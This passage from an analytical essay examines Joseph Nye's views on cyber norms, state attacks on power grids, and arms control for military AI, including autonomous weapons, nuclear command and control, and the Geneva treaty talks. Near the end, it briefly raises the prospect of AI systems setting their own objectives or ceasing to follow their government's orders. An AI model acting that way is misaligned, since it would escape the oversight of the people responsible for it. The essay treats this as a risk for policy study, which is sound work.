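The UN Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2004, with members from 15 countries, including Russia and the United States. Its 2015 report set out 11 voluntary norms. Nye considered four the most important: states should help others on request, leave civilian infrastructure alone, not interfere with the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks, and not let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts. G20 leaders endorsed the report, which was unusual for a UN expert group's report, and the General Assembly endorsed the norms that December.

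In the same month, hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid and left about 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. Nye blamed Russia, which had helped write the norms, though Russia denied responsibility. Nye noted that Russia might have argued that the rule applied only in peacetime and that it was already fighting a hybrid war with Ukraine, combining military force with other kinds of attack. This is a serious weakness in the norm, because governments have the strongest reasons to attack each other's power supplies when they are already in conflict.

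The agreement between Obama and Xi Jinping in September 2015 looked more successful at first. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. China had previously refused to treat commercial spying as a separate category. But private security companies cited by Nye reported that China kept the promise for only about a year. Nye noted that tariff wars were worsening relations at the time. This explanation does not fit the dates well, because China would have stopped keeping the promise in late 2016 or 2017, and the main tariff war began in 2018.

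It is also hard to say how much the norm contributed while the agreement lasted. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and threatened sanctions in the summer of 2015. Nye thought the threat helped change China's position. China may have been following the norm, or it may only have been responding to a threat that later faded.

Nye then helped to write some norms himself, as a member of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts that a Dutch think tank set up in 2017. The commission proposed eight:

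- States should protect the "public core" of the internet, including the domain name system, from attack.
- They should not interfere with the technical systems used in elections.
- They should not tamper with products in the supply chain.
- They should not take over other people's devices to build botnets.
- They should have a transparent process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws.
- They should encourage prompt repair of those flaws.
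- They should require basic cyber security by law.
- They should stop private companies from "hacking back" against their attackers.

*Eight Norms for Stability in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2019) describes norms as a "flexible middle ground between rigid treaties and taking no action at all". Nye admitted that these eight would not ensure stability on their own. No state had to accept them, and most states already had good reason to leave alone what the first norm protects.

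President Joe Biden took a more direct approach in June 2021 by giving Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits. A few months later, Nye (2021), in *US-Russian Cyber Stability Needs 'Drunken Party' Approach*, observed that the categories were very broad and that Washington had not responded strongly to later attacks from Russia. He suggested warning Moscow about the amount of damage instead of the target, as a neighbour might threaten to call the police if a party gets too loud. This is probably more realistic, but it makes a norm harder to enforce, because states can disagree more easily about how much damage is too much than about whether a power station was attacked.

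### Can a broken norm still restrain anyone?

Nye argued that a cyber norm still matters after a state violates it. Sceptics conclude from cases like Ukraine that governments sign norms and then do as they please, but Nye replied that they misunderstand how norms work. A violation weakens a norm if nobody responds. However, the norm gives other states a standard for holding the violator to account, makes their response more legitimate and helps them recruit allies.

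He also thought norms make deterrence work better. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, each player gains by cheating once, but both do better over time if neither cheats. Nye pointed to computer tournaments in which the most successful strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. To use it, players must know what counts as cheating, and a norm can give them a shared definition.

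They must also be able to tell who cheated. In a simple example that is not Nye's, two states each get 3 points a year when both hold back and 1 when both attack, and a state that attacks alone gets 5. The victim identifies the attacker with probability *q*. If it does, cooperation ends for good; otherwise it continues. Holding back is then the better choice only if a state values a point next year at 1/(1 + *q*) or more of a point this year. That threshold is 50 percent when attribution is certain and 83 percent when the chance of attribution is 20 percent, which is a lot to expect of a government at war.

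Nye's reply to the sceptics is reasonable but hard to refute, because he can say that a norm works if states keep it, that it still matters if they break it, and that norms take decades if they go on breaking it. Testing the reply requires looking at how other governments respond to a breach. If Nye is right, they should cite the norm, find it easier to act together and penalise the violator in some way. If they repeatedly did none of these things, he would be wrong about accountability. If they did all three and attacks on protected targets continued at the same rate, he would be right about accountability, but the sceptics would be right that norms don't restrain states.

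The norms did badly on this test in the Ukrainian case. Nye remarked in 2017 that nobody had raised and debated the attack as a possible breach of the 2015 norms. In his interview with The CyberWire, he similarly complained that the American response to Russian interference in the 2016 election was too weak to deter anyone.

### The norms in 2026

Diplomacy has continued much as Nye predicted. The expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, but later UN groups reaffirmed the 11 norms and added detail to them. On 11 July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed by consensus to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, as Meyer (2026) described in *Global Cyber Security*. It held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026.

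The mechanism kept the existing norms, but states still disagree about a treaty. At the July session the Russian delegation again stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that supports the same position. The mechanism works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* also reports that governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give a reason. The mechanism's two specialist groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

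A permanent forum should make it easier to remind governments of their promises, but it will not settle what those promises mean unless more governments say how they interpret them. Only 37 states have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

State behaviour has been less encouraging. In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's power grid and tried to deploy a data-destroying program called DynoWiper, but failed to cause widespread disruption. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026) reports that Britain and the European Union blamed a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. Governments had become more willing to hold an attacker to account than they were after the Ukrainian attack. But if the accusation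 is correct, Russia was still attacking power grids ten years after endorsing the norm against it. Russia was also not at war with Poland, so it could not easily claim that the peacetime norm did not apply.

Governments have not turned against their proxy hackers either. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes volunteers whom Russia coordinates to attack utilities in 20 NATO countries. Several delegations at the July session complained about states using proxies to hide their role, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Hackers linked to Iran have widened a campaign against industrial control systems in American and British water and energy facilities, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked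 Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026).

These cases show that the norm has not become a taboo in Nye's sense, since several governments seem willing to risk the damage to their reputations. We can't tell from them how many attacks there would have been without the norm. Governments have followed the norm against disrupting the internet's core much more closely, but mainly out of self-interest.

Some of the most worrying intrusions may not break the infrastructure norm. In *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, Jones (2026) reports that in August 2026 American authorities disrupted a Chinese-backed hacking operation that had targeted the Department of Energy and power companies for years. The norm forbids damage, and a hacker can spend years inside a power company's network without causing any. Nye accepted that it would be hard to forbid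 planting programs for espionage, and in 2015 he wrote in The Huffington Post that agreements on spying and "preparing the battlefield" would take longer. He told The CyberWire that he would not be surprised if the United States was inside Russian and Chinese grids too. If it was, a rule against such intrusions would require Washington to give up its own access without a reliable way to check that Russia and China had done the same.

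## What did Nye say about restraint in military AI, and do his lessons carry over?

Nye wrote much less about AI than about cyberspace. His fullest statement on military AI is a July 2024 column, "AI and National Security", which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Artificial intelligence and national security* (2024). He wrote it after that summer's meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists that he co-chaired. The column covers autonomous weapons, biological terrorism and competition with China in fewer than a thousand words, and it does not outline a treaty.

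Nye called at least once for a treaty to control AI in warfare. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Professor Joseph Nye addressed the problem of norms for AI*, he did so at a Harvard conference in September 2018, where he also suggested international institutions to monitor each country's AI programmes. The institute's summary gives no further details.

Nye sounded less sure three years later. In *Our AI Odyssey* (Nye, 2021), a review of a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, he wrote that "it is not yet clear what arms control for AI would look like." Inspectors can count missiles, but swarms of drones are harder to check, and the algorithms that guide them are harder still. He doubted that governments could limit AI capabilities in general, because civilians use the same technology everywhere, but thought they might do something about military targeting.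 He was firm only that automatic decisions should be kept away from nuclear weapons. He also wished the book had said more about how to control AI, though his own column gives little detail on that either.

Nye's column reports "little optimism in Aspen about the prospects for AI arms control", even though Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous autumn to hold talks on AI. *The National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024) notes that the discussions were strictly off the record, so nobody outside the meeting can check who was pessimistic or why. Nye also reported a consensus among the experts there that China was only a year or two behind the United States, which may help explain the pessimism. A country with a narrow lead is afraid to pause, and its rival won't agree to stay behind, which is much the same reason Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan.

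### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when they approve each use of force, and "on the loop" when they set limits and supervise a system that can act without approval. Nye wrote that the Pentagon had long required a human in the loop, but that in some cases, such as defence against incoming missiles, there is no time for human approval. In those cases, he wrote, people should tightly define in the code what the weapon can and cannot do.

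Nye overstated the American rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Nye had made a similar mistake in 2021, when he wrote that the United States said it would not possess weapons that make lethal decisions without human operators. The directive allows such weapons if they pass a review by senior officials. A ban would therefore require the United States to give up more than Nye's account implies.

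In his 2011 article on nuclear lessons, Nye was already considering what people can decide when there is no time. He compared the 30 minutes of warning before a nuclear strike with the 300 milliseconds between a computer detecting hostile malware and a response disarming it. "What happens to the human factor in the decision loop?" he asked. He answered that commanders would have to delegate authority in advance, under carefully written rules of engagement. In his 2024 column, he applied much the same answer to weapons.

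This works best when the machine has a narrow job. Warships have carried automatic anti-missile guns for decades, and an object flying toward a ship faster than sound is unlikely to be a civilian. A drone looking for soldiers in a village has a much harder task, because the laws of war require it to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and nobody can list in advance every situation it will meet.

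Small error rates also matter more when a machine acts often. Suppose an automatic cyber defence faces 10 million attempted intrusions a day, the figure the Pentagon once reported. If it strikes back at one in a thousand and picks the wrong computer in one of every thousand strikes, it will attack ten innocent computers a day, some of which may belong to a hospital or to another nuclear power.

Nye wrote that Russian jamming forced the Ukrainians to program devices to make the final decision to fire on their own. He offered this as a case for putting humans on the loop, but an operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot supervise it or call it back. Humans then control only how the drone is programmed and whether to launch it. Jamming is common in war, so an army that starts with a human on the loop may often lose that supervision.

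### AI and biological weapons

Nye called the use of AI in biological warfare or terrorism one of the technology's most frightening dangers. When governments banned biological weapons in 1972, they commonly believed that the weapons were of little use, because a disease could spread back to the side that released it. Nye thought synthetic biology might make possible a weapon that harms one group and spares another. This possibility weakens the ban as a precedent, though it was one of his favourites. If biological weapons became more useful, governments would have less reason to keep the ban, and it has no inspectors to catch governments that break it.

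Terrorists worried Nye for another reason, because some want to kill as many people as possible and don't care about blowback. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo in 1995. He wrote that a modern equivalent could use AI to develop a contagious virus. Aum had tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin, and had failed despite having money and trained scientists. That failure supports his concern if the cult lacked advice that an AI model could give, but less so if it lacked practical laboratory skill.

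Nye also quoted a RAND study's estimate that resurrecting a virus like smallpox could cost as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine could cost over $1 billion. The comparison shows how heavily the costs favour the attacker, but not how much AI adds to the danger.

None of Nye's four means of dissuasion works well against such a group, because it has no reputation to protect, isn't entangled with its victims, and may welcome retaliation. The remaining option is denial, which here means stopping the group from getting what it needs. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* suggests starting with the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Even a terrorist with excellent instructions has to obtain genetic material and equipment, and sellers can check their customers. But neither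 China nor Russia belongs to the Australia Group, so governments would need a separate arrangement with these two countries, which are among the most important suppliers.

### The nuclear precedents

Nye's column ends with three nuclear precedents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has 191 members, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and in 1978 the leading nuclear suppliers agreed to restrain exports of the most sensitive plants and knowledge. He wrote that this kind of precedent "suggests some paths for AI", while admitting that AI and nuclear technology plainly differ. He did not say what the paths or the differences were, so any fuller account is inference.

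Nye knew the 1978 agreement best because he was running Carter's non-proliferation policy at the time. The United States, the Soviet Union and other suppliers published guidelines that called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make material for bombs. The suppliers only had to agree that more nuclear powers would be bad for all of them, and could do so without trusting each other with their own arsenals.

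Nye did not think such controls had to be perfect. In another column that month, Nye (2024) credited Carter's policy with stopping the French sale to Pakistan and a German one to Brazil, and wrote that slowing proliferation "can make all the difference" even if nobody can stop it. Pakistan still built a bomb, using enrichment technology it got by other means. In a column the Taipei Times (2025) published on the day he died, Nye said the wider set of rules and institutions had discouraged proliferation "haltingly and imperfectly". By that standard, an AI agreement could be worth having even if it were only partly effective.

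Earlier in the same column, Nye described American controls on advanced chips, but he did not connect them to the 1978 guidelines. The two look similar but have different purposes. The guidelines united rivals against the spread of a technology to other countries, whereas the chip controls are meant to hold back the main rival. In that respect they have more in common with the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc. A closer parallel to 1978 would be an agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep the most dangerous models away from everyone else. That would be hard to arrange while companies in both countries publish models that anyone can download.

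### Code or nuclear material?

Whether the precedents apply depends partly on which stage of AI one has in mind. The following comparison is not Nye's.

| Stage | What it requires | What an outsider can see | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity | The site, but not what it is training | Enrichment plants |
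| Copying a finished model | Storage and a connection | Almost nothing | Malicious code |
| Guiding a drone | A small processor | The drone, but not how it decides | Malicious code |

Export controls and inspections can target the first stage, because few companies make the best chips or the machines that produce them, and a very large data centre is hard to hide. But nuclear inspectors can measure the dangerous material, which AI inspectors could not do. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount does not change from year to year. There is no equivalent fixed number of chips for a dangerous AI model, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing power.

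Controls on training also come too late for much of the AI already used in war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that many AI weapons rely on models and tools from civilian research. Its examples include the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine, reportedly with AI-based targeting. Such software doesn't need a giant data centre, and an arms control agency couldn't find every copy, just as it couldn't find every cyber weapon.

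So Nye's scepticism about cyber treaties fits autonomous weapons, which he mainly wrote about, better than his nuclear precedents do. Those precedents are a better fit for the development of the most powerful general models.

### Limits on use

In 2021, Nye suggested that governments might limit targeting, if not AI itself. This resembles the taboo he wanted on cyberattacks against certain targets. But a breach of a limit on autonomy is much harder to notice than a cyberattack that cuts off power. A drone that waited for approval and one that did not may look the same and cause the same damage, and an army can change one into the other with a software update.

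A rule about targets would be easier to check than a rule about autonomy, and the laws of war already include one. It would cover an autonomous drone that bombs a hospital, but it would not satisfy people who object to a machine deciding to kill anyone, including a soldier.

Governments must also want the limit. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) call arms control the exception when countries compete for weapons, though they count informal and even tacit restraint as successes. They point out that verification can itself be an obstacle, because a country that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal something its enemy can use. In the version published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), they compare nuclear with chemical weapons to show that a weapon's horror is not enough to make governments give it up. Governments weigh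 that horror against military value, and the major powers have kept nuclear weapons, which are more destructive than chemical ones.

By this test, autonomous weapons are a poor candidate for a ban. They are useful in Ukraine now, and an army that gave them up would be more vulnerable to jamming. Automated nuclear launch decisions are a much better candidate, since no government gains much by letting a computer make them, and each would benefit from a rival's restraint. The United States and Britain both pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of these decisions, but Russia and China had not done so as of February 2024 (Foreign Affairs, 2024). When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

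The Lima statement matches the one rule Nye had stated without hesitation. It also resembles his account of how the nuclear taboo began, with leaders who were prudent for their own reasons. But the statement includes no means of verification and does not define control. A president may make the final decision and still depend on software that selects which warnings to show. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye had listed AI and cyberattacks among the new problems for nuclear command and control. Writing for the Arms Control Association, Darryl Scarborough argues that governments must now turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

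### Washington, Beijing and Geneva

The best-known proposal for AI arms control from Nye's circle came from Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard colleague who attended the same Aspen meeting. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Biden and Xi to discuss the risks in person and set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. In the longer run, they wanted formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI programmes, and an international agency like the IAEA.

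They were more specific than Nye about how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, it is digital and hard to observe, and it is advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations. They also rejected calls for a pause or for a global authority over AI, because no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. That reasoning also casts doubt on the agency they proposed. The IAEA can inspect most countries because they have promised not to build the bomb, but it does not stop the nuclear powers from keeping theirs. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA might police every country except the United States and China.

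Nye agreed with Kissinger and Allison on more than he disputed. All three thought rivals could find shared interests. In a 2024 Project Syndicate interview, *Joseph S. Nye, Jr., Says More…*, Nye said that unofficial talks can convey information better than formal meetings. Kissinger and Allison put more faith than Nye did in a deal between two leaders. The Lima statement suggests that such a deal is possible on a narrow point where both already agree. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* is closer to Nye's method. It recommends that both sides start with steps to reduce risk, and suggests that norms could come to stigmatise unethical uses of AI as they did nuclear weapons.

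The UN talks that Nye described as stuck in 2024 are still stuck. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. More than 100 states had wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The talks will now continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

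The majority could write a treaty elsewhere. Frustrated governments did this with landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left because they want mines to defend themselves. Countries might also refuse to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, or later leave it, though Nye would probably have replied that it could still give other governments a standard for judging an attack.

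### Whether governments can learn fast enough

Nye said that nuclear norms took two decades to develop. If norms for autonomous weapons take as long, counting from the start of UN talks in 2014, they would be in place in 2034. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years, or by 2028. The Geneva talks are next due to produce a result in 2028.

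Nye gave little attention to artificial general intelligence, software capable of any intellectual task. In 2021 he called it a "bogeyman". By 2024 he took it more seriously and reported estimates that it was anywhere from a few years to a few decades away, but he quickly returned to the risks of existing systems. His framework would be little help if an AI system stopped following its government's orders, because norms and deterrence work on governments that care about their reputations and fear retaliation.

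Some nuclear controls came faster. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the nuclear suppliers published their guidelines less than four years later. They could move quickly because there were few of them, the 1968 treaty had already set the goal, and the Indian test had shown them what their exports could be used for. Governments trying to control AI could similarly prepare by working out proposals before they need them. Nye advised them to "pick up their pace".

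In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye compared nuclear weapons to a crystal ball because leaders could see in advance how terrible a war would be. AI may not give them such a clear warning. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the army that used it can blame the operator, enemy jamming or a fault it has since repaired. Other governments may then conclude that they need better software rather than an agreement.
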